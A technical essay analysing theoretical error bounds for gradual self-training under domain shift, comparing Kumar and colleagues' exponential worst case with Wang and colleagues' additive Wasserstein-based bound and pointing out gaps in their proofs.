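At step 1, the old model gives the 1% at −0.49 the wrong pseudo-label, −1, and labels everything else correctly. The learner then picks the classifier that best fits these labels. If the boundary stays at 0, the mislabelled group has a loss of 0.51 per example and the slice at 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 per example, for a total of 0.51% + 0.25% = 0.76%. The perfect classifier contradicts the pseudo-labels of the whole mislabelled group, which gives it a loss of 1%, so the learner chooses the old boundary instead.

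Let $M$ be the mislabelled share of the data and $v$ the slice at 0.5. The old boundary has a loss of $0.51M + 0.5v$ against the pseudo-labels, and the perfect classifier has a loss of $M$, so the old boundary is better when $v < 0.98M$. Up to step 11, every slice in the example is half a percentage point smaller than the group it will join, which is just small enough. Boundaries slightly to the left of 0 are worse because they add more loss on the mislabelled group than they remove on the slice. Boundaries slightly to the right are worse too, because the correctly labelled positives outnumber the mislabelled ones.

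That last condition fails at step 12, when the mislabelled group (32.5%) outnumbers the positives at 1 (17.5%). The boundary that best fits the pseudo-labels then moves right, to 0.51. The last slice is on the wrong side of it when it arrives at 0.5, so the error reaches 50% at step 13 and stays there.

The position −0.1 in the preprint's appendix is too close to the slice. At step 1 the mislabelled group would have a loss of 0.9 per example if the boundary stayed at 0, and the total would be 0.9% + 0.25% = 1.15%. The perfect classifier's 1% is lower, so the first retraining would correct every mistake and the error would fall to zero. With the group at −0.1, the boundary stays put only if each slice is at most a fifth of the mislabelled group. Moving the group to −0.49 repairs the example for $e_0 = 1\%$, and a smaller $e_0$ only requires a position closer to −0.5. The claim that the error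 can grow exponentially therefore survives. (The formal version also spaces the positives near 1 slightly apart, because it uses a definition of distance under which a pile of examples at one point cannot be split.)

For the first 11 steps, retraining produces exactly the source model again, but self-training still limits how fast the shift can increase the error. If 1.5% of the data moved to 0.5 at step 1, the old boundary would have a loss of 1.26% against the pseudo-labels, and retraining would replace it with one that labels everything correctly. The shift has to start with small slices to avoid this. If the model never retrained, the shift could move all the remaining positives across the boundary in the first two steps.

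### In what sense the bound is tight

The general statement covers any $e_0$ up to 25% and any $T$. There is a chain of $2T$ steps that satisfies all the assumptions and ends with a loss of at least

$$\min\big(0.5,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{T} e_0\big).$$

Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight because this example rules out any bound on gradual self-training that relies only on these assumptions and grows more slowly than exponentially. For instance, a bound of $e_0$ times the cube of the number of steps would fail. With $e_0 = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and 40 steps, that bound would limit the loss to about 6%, but the loss in the example reaches 50%.

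It also means that a better source model does little to delay large errors. With $e_0 = 0.1\%$ instead of 1%, the error in this kind of chain reaches 50% at step 19 instead of step 13.

Tightness in this sense does not establish the size of the growth factor. The error in the example roughly doubles every two steps, or grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step. The factor $\beta$ in the bound is at least 2, and for steps of 0.99 it is 200, so with $e_0 = 1\%$ the bound is vacuous after one step.

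Part of this gap comes from the example's slow schedule. The next slice can leave 1 while the previous one is still crossing the boundary. Each slice can then be nearly as large as the whole mislabelled group, so the error almost doubles at every step, growing from 1% to about 30% in six steps.

Shorter steps slow the growth without stopping it. Suppose that no example may move more than 0.5 at a time, so that $\beta = 4$. Let the mislabelled group stay at −0.99, and let each slice stop at 0.5, 0.01 and −0.49 on its way there. The same comparison of losses shows that the boundary stays at 0 as long as the slice is smaller than the group, so the error can almost double every four steps. For each doubling, a slice must move about two margins, however many steps it takes. In this family of examples, the growth therefore depends on the distance moved but not on the number of steps, whereas the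 bound depends on both.

### The same process without shift

If the domain never changes, the loss is at most $(T+1)e_0$, as shown in the previous section (Proposition 3.8). For $e_0 = 1\%$ and 13 steps, that is 14%, while the shifting chain has reached 50% by then. Retraining cannot increase the number of examples near the boundary, as measured by $U$. But in the shifting chain, each new slice brings in more of these examples, and in larger numbers as the mislabelled group grows.

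The earlier example with groups of 2% and 1.9% is a rounded version of Example A.8 in the appendix. The general construction works for any $e_0$ below 25% and any small $\epsilon$. With $\delta = \epsilon/3$, a share $a = e_0/(1+\delta)$ of the data is at 0 and a slightly smaller share, $a - \delta$, is at 1. The rest of the layout is the same. The source model has its boundary at $\delta$ and a loss of at most $e_0$. After one round of retraining, the loss is at least $2e_0 - \epsilon$.

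This example assumes infinite data, since the new classifier trains on the whole distribution $P$ and not on a sample from it. The doubling is therefore not an accident of sampling. (The appendix gives the new classifier as $w = 1$, $b = 1$, but $b$ has to be −1. With $b = 1$ the boundary would be at −1 and every example would be correct with full margin.)

A second round adds no further error. The groups at 0 and 1 are already misclassified, and the next positives, at 10, are too far away for the boundary to misclassify them. Kumar and colleagues give no example in which the loss keeps rising by $e_0$ each round, so the linear bound may be pessimistic for long runs.

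### How contrived is the example?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a bound with slower growth needs either stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they think a different algorithm is unlikely to work. They express this doubt in both the preprint and the ICML version, although their first suggestion for future work in the ICML version is better algorithms for gradual shift.

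The example concerns only gradual self-training, so it does not establish that other algorithms would fail. A learner could detect the problem by counting predicted labels. Half of the labelled source examples are positive, and the theorem assumes that this proportion never changes, yet by step 10 the classifier labels only 33.5% of the data positive. An algorithm that kept the predicted proportions fixed would have to put the boundary in the wide gap, which is the correct place. Counting would not always be enough, because in a two-dimensional version of the example, equal slices of both classes can be misclassified, and the predicted proportions then stay at 50% while the error grows. The more recent *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* also changes the algorithm, by accepting only some of the pseudo-labels at each round.

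The example relies on an unlucky source model. The labelled data allow a perfect classifier, and empirical risk minimisation would find it if the training sample included even one example from the mislabelled 1%. The chance of missing that group is 37% with 100 labelled examples and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000, the number used on Portraits. If the sample does miss it, every boundary between −9 and 0 fits equally well, and the example requires the one at the extreme right. This matters less than it may seem, because the example only requires a source model that makes some mistakes, and real ones do, often because no available classifier is perfect.

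The way the data shifts is harder to defend. At each step a few positives move by up to a full margin while the rest stay put, and the fraction that moves has to grow with the classifier's error. If that fraction is slightly too large, retraining corrects every mistake. There is no reason to expect ageing sensors or changing hairstyles to shift examples this selectively. If the whole positive class moved left by 0.5 instead, the boundary would follow it and the error would stay at 1%. Kumar and colleagues write in the ICML version that gradual self-training helps when most of the distribution shifts a little, but may not be enough when a small part of it shifts a lot.

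The worst case also requires the mislabelled examples to be far from correctly labelled ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports an experiment that sorted wrongly pseudo-labelled examples into five groups by their distance from a correctly labelled neighbour. Self-training corrected the closer ones more often. The training method there also pushes the network to give similar inputs the same label, so it is not the algorithm in Kumar's theorem. But distance has the same effect on the number line, where self-training corrects a mislabelled group 0.6 away from the first slice but not one 0.99 away. I expect this worst case to be rare where the data are dense and have no empty stretches.

 

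A shift that moves a few examples at a time across the boundary, never enough to provoke a correction, is much more plausible in malware detection than in a collection of yearbooks. Malware authors want the classifier to fail, they can choose which programs to alter, and they can often test whether a variant gets past a detector. *ADAPT* (2025), a pseudo-labelling method for detecting malware as it changes over time, cites Theorem 3.2 in its support and describes the repeated steps as an exponential improvement over direct adaptation. That is a generous reading, because the error the theorem permits grows exponentially.

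The margin assumption does not distinguish between these situations. In the chain above, $s$ is 0.99 regardless of slice size, while the Wasserstein-1 distance rises from 0.0025 at the first step to 0.17 at the last.

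## The Lipschitz assumption and the additive error bound

Wang and colleagues measure shift with an average distance, which, unlike $s$, depends on how many examples move. Their argument depends on how much a moved example's loss can change, not on whether the example can cross the decision boundary. If the loss changes gradually with the input, a small average movement changes the average loss only a little, and the changes along a chain add up instead of multiplying.

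### The premises

Wang and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. Every input has length at most 1.
2. Every allowed classifier is $R$-Lipschitz.
3. The loss is $\lambda$-Lipschitz in the score and in the label. Changing either one by some amount changes the loss by at most $\lambda$ times that amount.
4. In every domain, the Rademacher complexity of the set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ is at most $B/\sqrt{n}$:

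$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big] \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This is the earlier measure of how well the classifiers can fit coin flips. The $x_i$ are random inputs from the domain, and the $\sigma_i$ are the flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. A single fixed classifier has a complexity of 0, because it agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees. A family that can reproduce every pattern of signs with scores of $\pm 1$ has a complexity of 1 for every $n$, so it violates the assumption. Linear classifiers with weights of length at most $R$ satisfy the assumption with $B = R$.

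The conditions on the classifiers and their complexity are the same as in the ICML version of Kumar and colleagues' theorem. The limit on input length is new, since the linear version of that theorem limits only the mean squared length. Rescaling the data can meet this limit. Dividing every input by 10 makes all distances between inputs ten times shorter, but a classifier then needs an $R$ ten times as large to give the same scores. He and colleagues note that without rescaling, $B$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ when each of the $d$ input coordinates lies between 0 and 1. For a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, this factor is 32.

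The condition on the loss is much weaker than Kumar's, which allows only the ramp loss. The ramp loss satisfies it with $\lambda = 1$. The cross-entropy loss that most people use to train neural networks also satisfies it, for some larger $\lambda$, as long as the scores stay within a bounded range. The 0-1 error does not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. To bound the 0-1 error, one still needs a Lipschitz loss that is never smaller than it, such as the ramp loss.

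The two algorithms also differ slightly. Kumar's version uses the sign of the old classifier's score as the pseudo-label. Wang and colleagues train the new classifier to match the old classifier's output $h(x)$ directly, and they regard rounding that output to a hard label as a small change to the loss.

The list omits several of Kumar's conditions. It does not require each step to be shorter than the margin $1/R$, any domain to have a classifier with low loss, or the label proportions to stay fixed.

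### One classifier on two domains

Let $\varepsilon_P(h)$ be the average loss of a classifier $h$ on a domain $P$, measured against the true labels. Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues applies to any two domains $P$ and $Q$ and any classifier and loss that meet the two Lipschitz conditions:

$$|\varepsilon_P(h) - \varepsilon_Q(h)| \;\le\; \lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\; W_p(P,Q).$$

The proof couples the two domains. Choose any transport plan $\gamma$ from $P$ to $Q$. It pairs examples $(x,y)$ from $P$ with examples $(x',y')$ from $Q$, so the difference between the two average losses is an average over pairs:

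$$\varepsilon_P(h) - \varepsilon_Q(h) = \int \big[\ell(h(x),y) - \ell(h(x'),y')\big]\, d\gamma.$$

For a single pair, change the score first and then the label. The two Lipschitz conditions give

$$|\ell(h(x),y) - \ell(h(x'),y')| \;\le\; \lambda R\,\|x-x'\| + \lambda\,|y-y'| \;\le\; \lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\,\big(\|x-x'\| + |y-y'|\big),$$

where the last step works because $R$ and 1 are both smaller than $\sqrt{R^2+1}$. The expression in brackets is the distance between the two examples. Averaging over all pairs therefore gives $\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}$ times the average distance that the plan moves an example. This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, whose average distance is $W_1(P,Q)$. Since $W_1 \le W_p$, the lemma follows.

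The last line of the proof also shows that the lemma is strongest for $p = 1$ and that the versions for larger $p$ follow from it. In the earlier example, where 1% of a category jumps from $-1$ to $+1$, suppose $R = \lambda = 1$. The lemma then limits the change in loss to 2.8 percentage points using $W_1 = 0.02$, but to 28 points using $W_2 = 0.2$. With the ramp loss, the true change is at most 1 point.

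The constant $\sqrt{R^2+1}$ is slightly larger than necessary and could be replaced by the larger of $R$ and 1. In the first step of the example with two points per domain, every point moves by 2/3 and the source model's ramp loss rises from 0 to 2/3. The bound on this increase is exactly 2/3 with the smaller constant and 0.94 with $\sqrt{R^2+1}$.

Lemma 1 explains why Kumar's other conditions can be dropped. If the source model has a loss of $e_0$ and the next domain is close, the model has nearly the same loss there. A small shift is therefore enough to guarantee that some allowed classifier does well in the new domain. In the earlier example, the two classes moved from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.1$, and no classifier with $R = 1$ could do well any more. There $W_1$ is 0.9, and the bound in the lemma allows any ramp loss up to 1.

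The distance $W_1$ also accounts for changes in the label proportions. In the earlier example where the share of positives rose from 1% to 50%, 49% of the probability has to switch label, so $W_1$ is at least 0.98. The lemma's bound is then vacuous but still true, unlike the one from the exponential formula.

The lemma does not involve self-training, so it applies directly to the source domain $\mu_0$ and the target domain $\mu_T$. It bounds the unadapted source model's loss on the target by $e_0 + \lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\,W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T)$. By the triangle inequality, the distance $W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T)$ is at most the total shift $T\Delta$.

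### One step of self-training

Proposition 1 adds the retraining. A classifier $h$ labels $n$ examples from the new domain $Q$, and $h'$ is the classifier that fits those pseudo-labels best. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\varepsilon_Q(h') - \varepsilon_P(h)| \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(W_p(P,Q) + \frac{\lambda B + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The $\mathcal{O}$ hides constant factors, among them the $\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}$ of Lemma 1. For the proof, let $\hat\varepsilon_Q$ be the average loss on the $n$ examples against their true labels (the learner doesn't have these labels, but the analysis may use them), and let $c$ be an allowance for sampling error. Then

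$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_Q(h') &\le \hat\varepsilon_Q(h') + c && \text{(the sample resembles the domain)}\\
&= \hat\varepsilon_Q(h) + c && \text{(}h'\text{ and }h\text{ agree on the sample)}\\
&\le \varepsilon_Q(h) + 2c && \text{(the sample resembles the domain)}\\
&\le \varepsilon_P(h) + \lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\,W_p(P,Q) + 2c && \text{(Lemma 1)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The size of $c$ follows from the complexity assumption. Talagrand's lemma implies that a $\lambda$-Lipschitz loss multiplies the complexity of the classifiers by at most $\lambda$, which produces the term $\lambda B/\sqrt{n}$. The second line, and so the whole proposition, requires $h'$ to reproduce the old classifier's output on every training example.

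That line is also why the old loss appears only once. In Kumar's proof, the new classifier can fit wrong pseudo-labels while missing correct ones, so the share of wrong labels counts twice. Here that can't happen, because the new classifier gives the same outputs as the old one on the sample.

The proposition bounds the difference in loss in both directions, but the printed proof covers only an increase. As stated, the proposition implies that when the shifts are small and data is plentiful, a step of gradual self-training can reduce the loss only slightly.

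### Adding up the steps

Applying Proposition 1 to each step of the chain and adding the results gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \;\le\; e_0 + \mathcal{O}\!\left(T\Delta + T\,\frac{\lambda B + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the average loss on domain $t$. For fixed $\lambda$, $B$ and $\delta$, this is $e_0 + \mathcal{O}(T\Delta + T/\sqrt{n})$. Each step contributes its own shift and its own sampling error, and nothing multiplies the error from earlier steps. (As in the exponential bound, the logarithm needs an extra $T$ if all the steps are to succeed together.)

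An additive bound can still be large. With $R = \lambda = 1$ and the ramp loss, the shift term alone reaches 100% once the total shift exceeds 0.71. For the three-layer network in the earlier example, with $R = 125$, the threshold is 0.008. The sampling term is no smaller than before, and adds about 15 percentage points per step with $B = 1$, 2,000 examples per domain and the constants from Kumar's bound. To keep the total sampling error constant as the chain gets longer, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $T^2$. This is much slower than under the exponential bound, where $n$ has to grow by a factor of at least 4 for every extra step.

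### The online-learning argument

Wang and colleagues call this sum naive. It rises with every extra step even if the total shift stays the same, whereas experiments had found that a moderately large $T$ works best. They therefore add a second argument from online learning, the theory of learners that receive data in sequence and update as they go. They treat the source domain as the first round and its true labels as pseudo-labels.

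The general theorem they use comes from work by Kuznetsov and Mohri on forecasting time series. It compares a classifier's loss on the last domain with a weighted average of its losses on all domains so far. The weights $q_0,\dots,q_T$ add up to 1. The gap between the two quantities, for the classifier that makes it largest, is the discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{disc}(\mathbf{q}_{T+1}) = \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\Big(\varepsilon_T(h) - \sum_{t=0}^{T} q_t\,\varepsilon_t(h)\Big).$$

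If the domain never changes, the discrepancy is zero. Otherwise Lemma 1 limits it, because a domain $k$ steps before the last one differs from it by about $k\Delta$. With equal weights, the average domain is about half a chain away, so Lemma 2 gives a discrepancy of at most $\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\,(T+1)\Delta/2$. (This treats all shifts as equal. If the whole shift comes in the last step, the figure roughly doubles, but it is still of order $T\Delta$.)

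Putting all the weight on the last domain makes the discrepancy zero, so equal weights do not minimise this bound, although both the conference paper and the later journal version state that they do. Equal weights reduce sampling error, because they spread the average over the examples from every domain.

The theorem also needs a different measure of flexibility. Ordinary Rademacher complexity assumes independent examples, but in a sequence the next example may depend on what came before. Sequential Rademacher complexity therefore lets an opponent choose each example after seeing the earlier coin flips. The possible choices form a binary tree that branches at every flip, with one tree $\mathscr{X}$ for inputs and one tree $\mathscr{Y}$ for labels:

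$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{seq}}_t(\mathcal{H}) = \sup_{\mathscr{X},\mathscr{Y}} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \sigma_\tau\, q_\tau\, \ell\big(h(\mathscr{X}_\tau(\sigma)),\, \mathscr{Y}_\tau(\sigma)\big)\Big].$$

For linear classifiers, this is at most $R/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ examples, so the opponent gains little. For $R$-Lipschitz neural networks with $L$ layers, it is of order $R\sqrt{(\log t)^{3(L-1)}/t}$.

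Applied directly, the time-series theorem counts each domain as one observation. A chain of ten domains then gives about ten data points, and the bound contains terms of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ that remain even with unlimited data in every domain. Wang and colleagues solve this by counting each example as an observation. They imagine a buffer that holds $n$ examples. New examples enter one at a time, and when the buffer is full, the model retrains on its contents and empties it. The training is unchanged, but the sequence now has $n(T+1)$ observations. Because the distribution does not shift within a domain, the discrepancy does not grow, and the terms of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ become terms of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$.

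### Theorem 1, term by term

The resulting theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. In its general form, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \;\le\; \bar\varepsilon + \mathrm{disc}(\mathbf{q}_{T+1}) + \|\mathbf{q}_{n(T+1)}\|_2\Big(1+\mathcal{O}\big(\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\big)\Big) + \mathcal{O}\Big(\sqrt{\log T}\;\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{seq}}_{n(T+1)}(\ell\circ\mathcal{H})\Big).$$

The first term, $\bar\varepsilon = \sum_t q_t\,\varepsilon_t(h_t)$, is the weighted average loss over the chain. The theorem has $h_t$ there, but the proof uses the final classifier $h_T$ in every domain, as the definition of discrepancy requires. The length of the vector of weights on single examples comes after the discrepancy and equals $1/\sqrt{n(T+1)}$ when all weights are equal. The last term contains the sequential complexity of the classifiers combined with the loss, $\ell\circ\mathcal{H}$.

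For neural networks with $L$ layers and equal weights, the theorem becomes

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \le e_0 + \mathcal{O}\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T\,\big(1+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1+\sqrt{(\log nT)^{3L-2}}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

Multiplied out, the bound has seven terms:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $e_0$ | loss of the source model on the source domain |
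| $T\Delta$ | total shift along the chain, from Lemma 1 and from the discrepancy |
| $T/\sqrt{n}$ | sampling error of $T$ retrainings on $n$ examples each |
| $T\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | allowance for an unrepresentative sample at each step |
| $1/\sqrt{nT}$ | sampling error of the average over the whole sequence |
| $\sqrt{(\log nT)^{3L-2}/(nT)}$ | flexibility of the network when examples arrive in sequence |
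| $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(nT)}$ | allowance for an unrepresentative sequence as a whole |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as $e_0 + \mathcal{O}(T\Delta + T/\sqrt{n}) + \widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(1/\sqrt{nT})$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The bound contains every term of the naive sum and adds more, so it is not more optimistic than that sum, although they present it that way. This is because the proof bounds the target loss of $h_T$ by its average loss over all domains, then bounds each loss in that average with the naive sum and Lemma 1.

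The new terms also contribute little to the order of the bound. For any $T \ge 1$, $1/\sqrt{nT}$ is no larger than $T/\sqrt{n}$. With ten steps of 2,000 examples each, they are 0.007 and 0.22. The paper's conclusion claims a better dependence on sample size, $1/\sqrt{nT}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound still contains the term $T/\sqrt{n}$.

The argument provides a term that falls as $T$ grows, and the paper uses this term to derive a best number of steps. But the naive sum is valid whenever Proposition 1 is, so leaving the term out gives a smaller bound.

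The logarithms that the tilde hides are not small either. The networks in the experiments have three layers. For $L = 3$ and 20,000 examples in total, $\sqrt{(\log nT)^{7}/(nT)}$ is about 22, and it falls below 1 only beyond roughly two billion examples. (Multiplying out the lemmas that the proof cites gives an exponent of $3L+1$ rather than $3L-2$, which makes it larger still.)

### What the journal version changes

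In 2024, He and colleagues, three of whom wrote the original paper, published an extended version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Lemma 1, Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 keep the same bounds. The theory section adds a step-by-step account of the online-learning view, an explanation of discrepancy, and the remark about $\sqrt{d}$. It also proves that the total shift is at least the distance from source to target, and equals it only when the intermediate domains lie in order on a shortest path between them. The rest of the paper is about generating such domains.

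To measure $\Delta$ without labels for the intermediate domains, He and colleagues also assume that there is a feature space in which the rule linking features to labels is the same in every domain. They write that the distance between two domains then reduces to the distance between their features.

The distance between two domains can be smaller when measured on features alone than on features and labels together, even if the rule linking features to labels stays the same. Suppose that all negatives have the feature value $-0.5$, all positives have $+0.5$, and the share of positives rises from 50% to 55%. The features move by 0.05 on average, since 5% of the probability moves a distance of 1. That 5% also changes label, which adds 2 to the distance it moves, so the joint distance is 0.15. Measuring the shift from unlabelled features would therefore understate it by a factor of three.

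### Restatements from 2026

Two papers from 2026 restate the additive bound for methods that generate a path between domains, and each handles the labels differently. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, train a network to predict the direction in which representations should move from one domain to the next. An encoder turns each input into a representation $z$, and $P_i^Z$ is the distribution of representations in domain $i$. Their Theorem 6.3 is

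$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_0(h) + L_\ell \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} W_1\big(P_i^Z, P_{i+1}^Z\big) + J^*, \qquad J^* = \min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\varepsilon_0(f) + \varepsilon_T(f)\big).$$

Huang and colleagues write $\lambda^*$ for $J^*$, which is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant $\lambda$. Because the distances here involve no labels, they also assume that the label has the same distribution given $z$ in every domain, and that the expected loss given $z$ is $L_\ell$-Lipschitz in $z$. The second condition appears in this form only in the appendix. The main text requires only that the loss be Lipschitz in $z$ for each fixed label, which is too weak. In the example with features at $\pm 0.5$, a classifier that labels everything positive has a ramp loss that is constant in $z$ for each label, so $L_\ell$ could be zero even though the classifier's error falls from 50% to 45%. The expected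 loss given $z$ drops from 1 at $-0.5$ to 0 at $+0.5$, so under the appendix's condition $L_\ell$ is at least 1 and the bound covers the change.

The theorem is about a single classifier $h$ that stays fixed along the whole chain. It contains no pseudo-labels or sampling term, so it also applies to a source model that is never adapted. The proof derives the inequality without $J^*$ and then adds $J^*$ to the bound, which is valid because $J^*$ is nonnegative, so the bound is tighter without it.

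A corollary links the distances to the training of the flow. If the flow that carries $P_i^Z$ to $P_{i+1}^Z$ has an average squared speed of at most $\eta_i$, then $W_1(P_i^Z,P_{i+1}^Z)$ is at most $\sqrt{\eta_i}$. How tight this bound is depends on which representations the method pairs up. With random pairs, $\eta_i$ is positive even when the two domains are identical. For example, when both are the same one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1, I get $\sqrt{\eta_i} \approx 0.66$.

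Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, generate intermediate domains by learning maps that carry samples from the source towards the target. Their Proposition 3.6 holds "under mild assumptions":

$$\varepsilon_{p_T}(h_T) \;\le\; e_0 + \iota\,\zeta\,\mathcal{C} + \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{stat}} + \varepsilon_{p_0}(h_T^*).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the source and target domains, $\iota$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $\zeta$ that of the classifiers, so $\iota\zeta$ corresponds to $\lambda R$. The term $\mathcal{C}$ is the sum of the transport and label-continuity costs along the path, so the bound depends explicitly on the labels. $\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{stat}}$ is the statistical error. The extra term $\varepsilon_{p_0}(h_T^*)$ is the source-domain loss of a reference classifier $h_T^*$. Theorem 1 has no such term, and because of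 it the bound can exceed $e_0$ even with unlimited data and $\mathcal{C} = 0$.

Unlike Huang's theorem, this one follows the classifier as it changes from $h_0$ to $h_T$. But Chen and colleagues also assume that each domain has a labelling function that is one of the allowed classifiers. If the labels are $\pm 1$ and the labelling function has Lipschitz constant $\zeta$, the two classes must be at least $2/\zeta$ apart. Kumar's bound requires the same gap for zero ramp loss, so Chen and colleagues are again assuming the separability that Wang and colleagues did not need.

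## How the two bounds fit together

Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case in which the error of gradual self-training grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues' additive bound covers the data in that example but grows only linearly in $T$. The two results are consistent because the additive bound is linear in $T$ only while the average shift $\Delta$ stays the same, and in the worst case $\Delta$ grows too.

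### Exponential in steps, linear in shift

In that chain, slices of the positive class move from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.49, where the classifier mislabels them. Each slice moves a total distance of 1.49 (1.1 with the positions that Kumar and colleagues give), so a slice with a share $v$ of the data adds $1.49v$ to the total shift in Wasserstein-1 distance and $v$ to the loss. Each slice is twice as large as the one before, so the loss and the total shift both grow exponentially, at a fixed ratio to each other.

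Lemma 1 limits how much the loss of a fixed classifier can change when the data shift. Here $R = \lambda = 1$, and with the smaller constant from the previous section (the larger of $R$ and 1) the limit is simply $e_0$ plus the total shift. Neither paper makes this comparison, but the numbers are easy to work out:

| Step | Error | Total shift so far | $e_0$ + total shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
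| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.007 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.022 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 0.052 | 6.2% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 0.112 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.231 | 24.1% |

The bound holds at every step and is at most about 1.5 times the true error. A result about a fixed classifier is enough because retraining leaves the source model unchanged for the first 11 steps.

The example rules out any bound that multiplies $e_0$ by a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially. The additive bound doesn't have that form, because its shift term stays the same when $e_0$ shrinks. That shift term is also the bound's main weakness, because it keeps the bound from falling below a constant times the total shift, even where the exponential bound is zero.

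### The additive bound also covers a model that never adapts

Lemma 1 also bounds the unadapted source model's loss on the target by $e_0 + \lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\,T\Delta$. The additive bound for gradual self-training contains the same two terms plus sampling error for every retraining, so it cannot show that gradual self-training is better than using the source model without adaptation.

For the unadapted model, one can replace $T\Delta$ in the bound with the direct distance from source to target, which is never larger. For example, if a set of digits rotates by 60 degrees and then rotates back, the direct distance is zero and the unadapted model's loss returns to $e_0$, but $T\Delta$ includes the shifts in both directions.

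In the example with two points per domain, gradual self-training makes no errors and the unadapted model gets everything wrong. Each of the two steps has length 2/3, so the shift term is $\sqrt{2} \times 4/3 \approx 1.89$, or 1.33 with the smaller constant. (The points lie slightly outside the unit ball that Wang and colleagues assume. Rescaling them reduces the 1.89 to 1.63.) A sharper proof of Lemma 1 would not help, because the unadapted model's loss is 100% here, and any bound that depends only on $e_0$ and the shift and also holds for that model must be at least as large.

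He and colleagues draw on the theory to advise generating intermediate domains along the shortest path between source and target. On that path, $T\Delta$ equals the direct distance, so the shift term is exactly the same as for the unadapted model, which uses no intermediate domains. The bound therefore does not explain why intermediate domains should help at all. The advice may well be good, and they report that their generated domains improve accuracy when the given ones are scarce.

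None of this is evidence against gradual self-training, because an upper bound can be far above the true loss. On Portraits, the method was clearly more accurate than the unadapted model. Even the exponential bound is enough to prove an advantage in some cases, including the one with two points per domain.

### The proof assumes that retraining reproduces the old model

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes, but does not show, that the old and new classifiers agree on every training example. Whether they do depends on the pseudo-labels and the loss.

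Suppose a new classifier is trained on soft labels, meaning the old classifier's actual outputs. If only an exact match minimises the training loss, as with squared difference or cross-entropy between predicted probabilities, then any classifier that minimises the loss agrees with the old one on the whole sample. This is because the old classifier is one of the candidates and fits its own outputs perfectly.

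But then training returns the old classifier, because a linear classifier on $d$ input coordinates has $d+1$ parameters, and $d+1$ examples in general position determine it completely. Kumar and colleagues use the same fact to argue against soft labels (Example 3.6), since the old model always minimises the loss and self-training may therefore never update it.

An exception occurs when the data leave some directions undetermined. In domain 1 of the example with two points per domain, the source model $w = (0,1)$ gives scores of $\pm 1/3$. The model $w = (0.3, 0.1)$ gives the same scores and classifies the target correctly. A learner that prefers short weight vectors would choose the second model and adapt successfully, but Proposition 1 does not account for this preference.

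### With hard labels the proposition is false

Hard labels keep only the sign of the old score, so the new classifier can differ from the old one. In the earlier example where one round of retraining nearly doubles the loss, the domain does not change, so $\Delta = 0$, and unlimited data remove the sampling term. Under Proposition 1, the loss would then stay exactly the same, but it rises from about 2% to 3.9%.

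This only counts as a counterexample if the example meets the premises, and as Kumar and colleagues present it, it does not. Two changes fix that:

- The inputs run from −10 to 10, and Wang and colleagues require a length of at most 1. Dividing every position by 10 and raising $R$ from 1 to 10 leaves all the scores unchanged.
- The intercept $b$ is unlimited, which makes the Rademacher complexity infinite. Restricting $b$ to values between −1 and 1 brings the complexity down to at most $11/\sqrt{n}$. The old classifier has $b$ just below 0 and the retrained one has $b = -1$, so both remain available.

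The ramp loss has $\lambda = 1$ for labels of $\pm 1$, so all the conditions now hold. The failure also occurs with finite data. As $n$ grows, it becomes nearly certain that the mislabelled group is still the larger of the two competing groups in the sample, while the increase that the proposition allows shrinks to zero.

The proposition also limits how much the loss can fall, and the counterexample to this bound is even simpler. In the two-point example, the source model has a loss of 2/3 on domain 1, and retraining it repeatedly on that domain lowers the loss to 0 without any shift. The proposition rules out this improvement, which is what makes gradual self-training work in the example.

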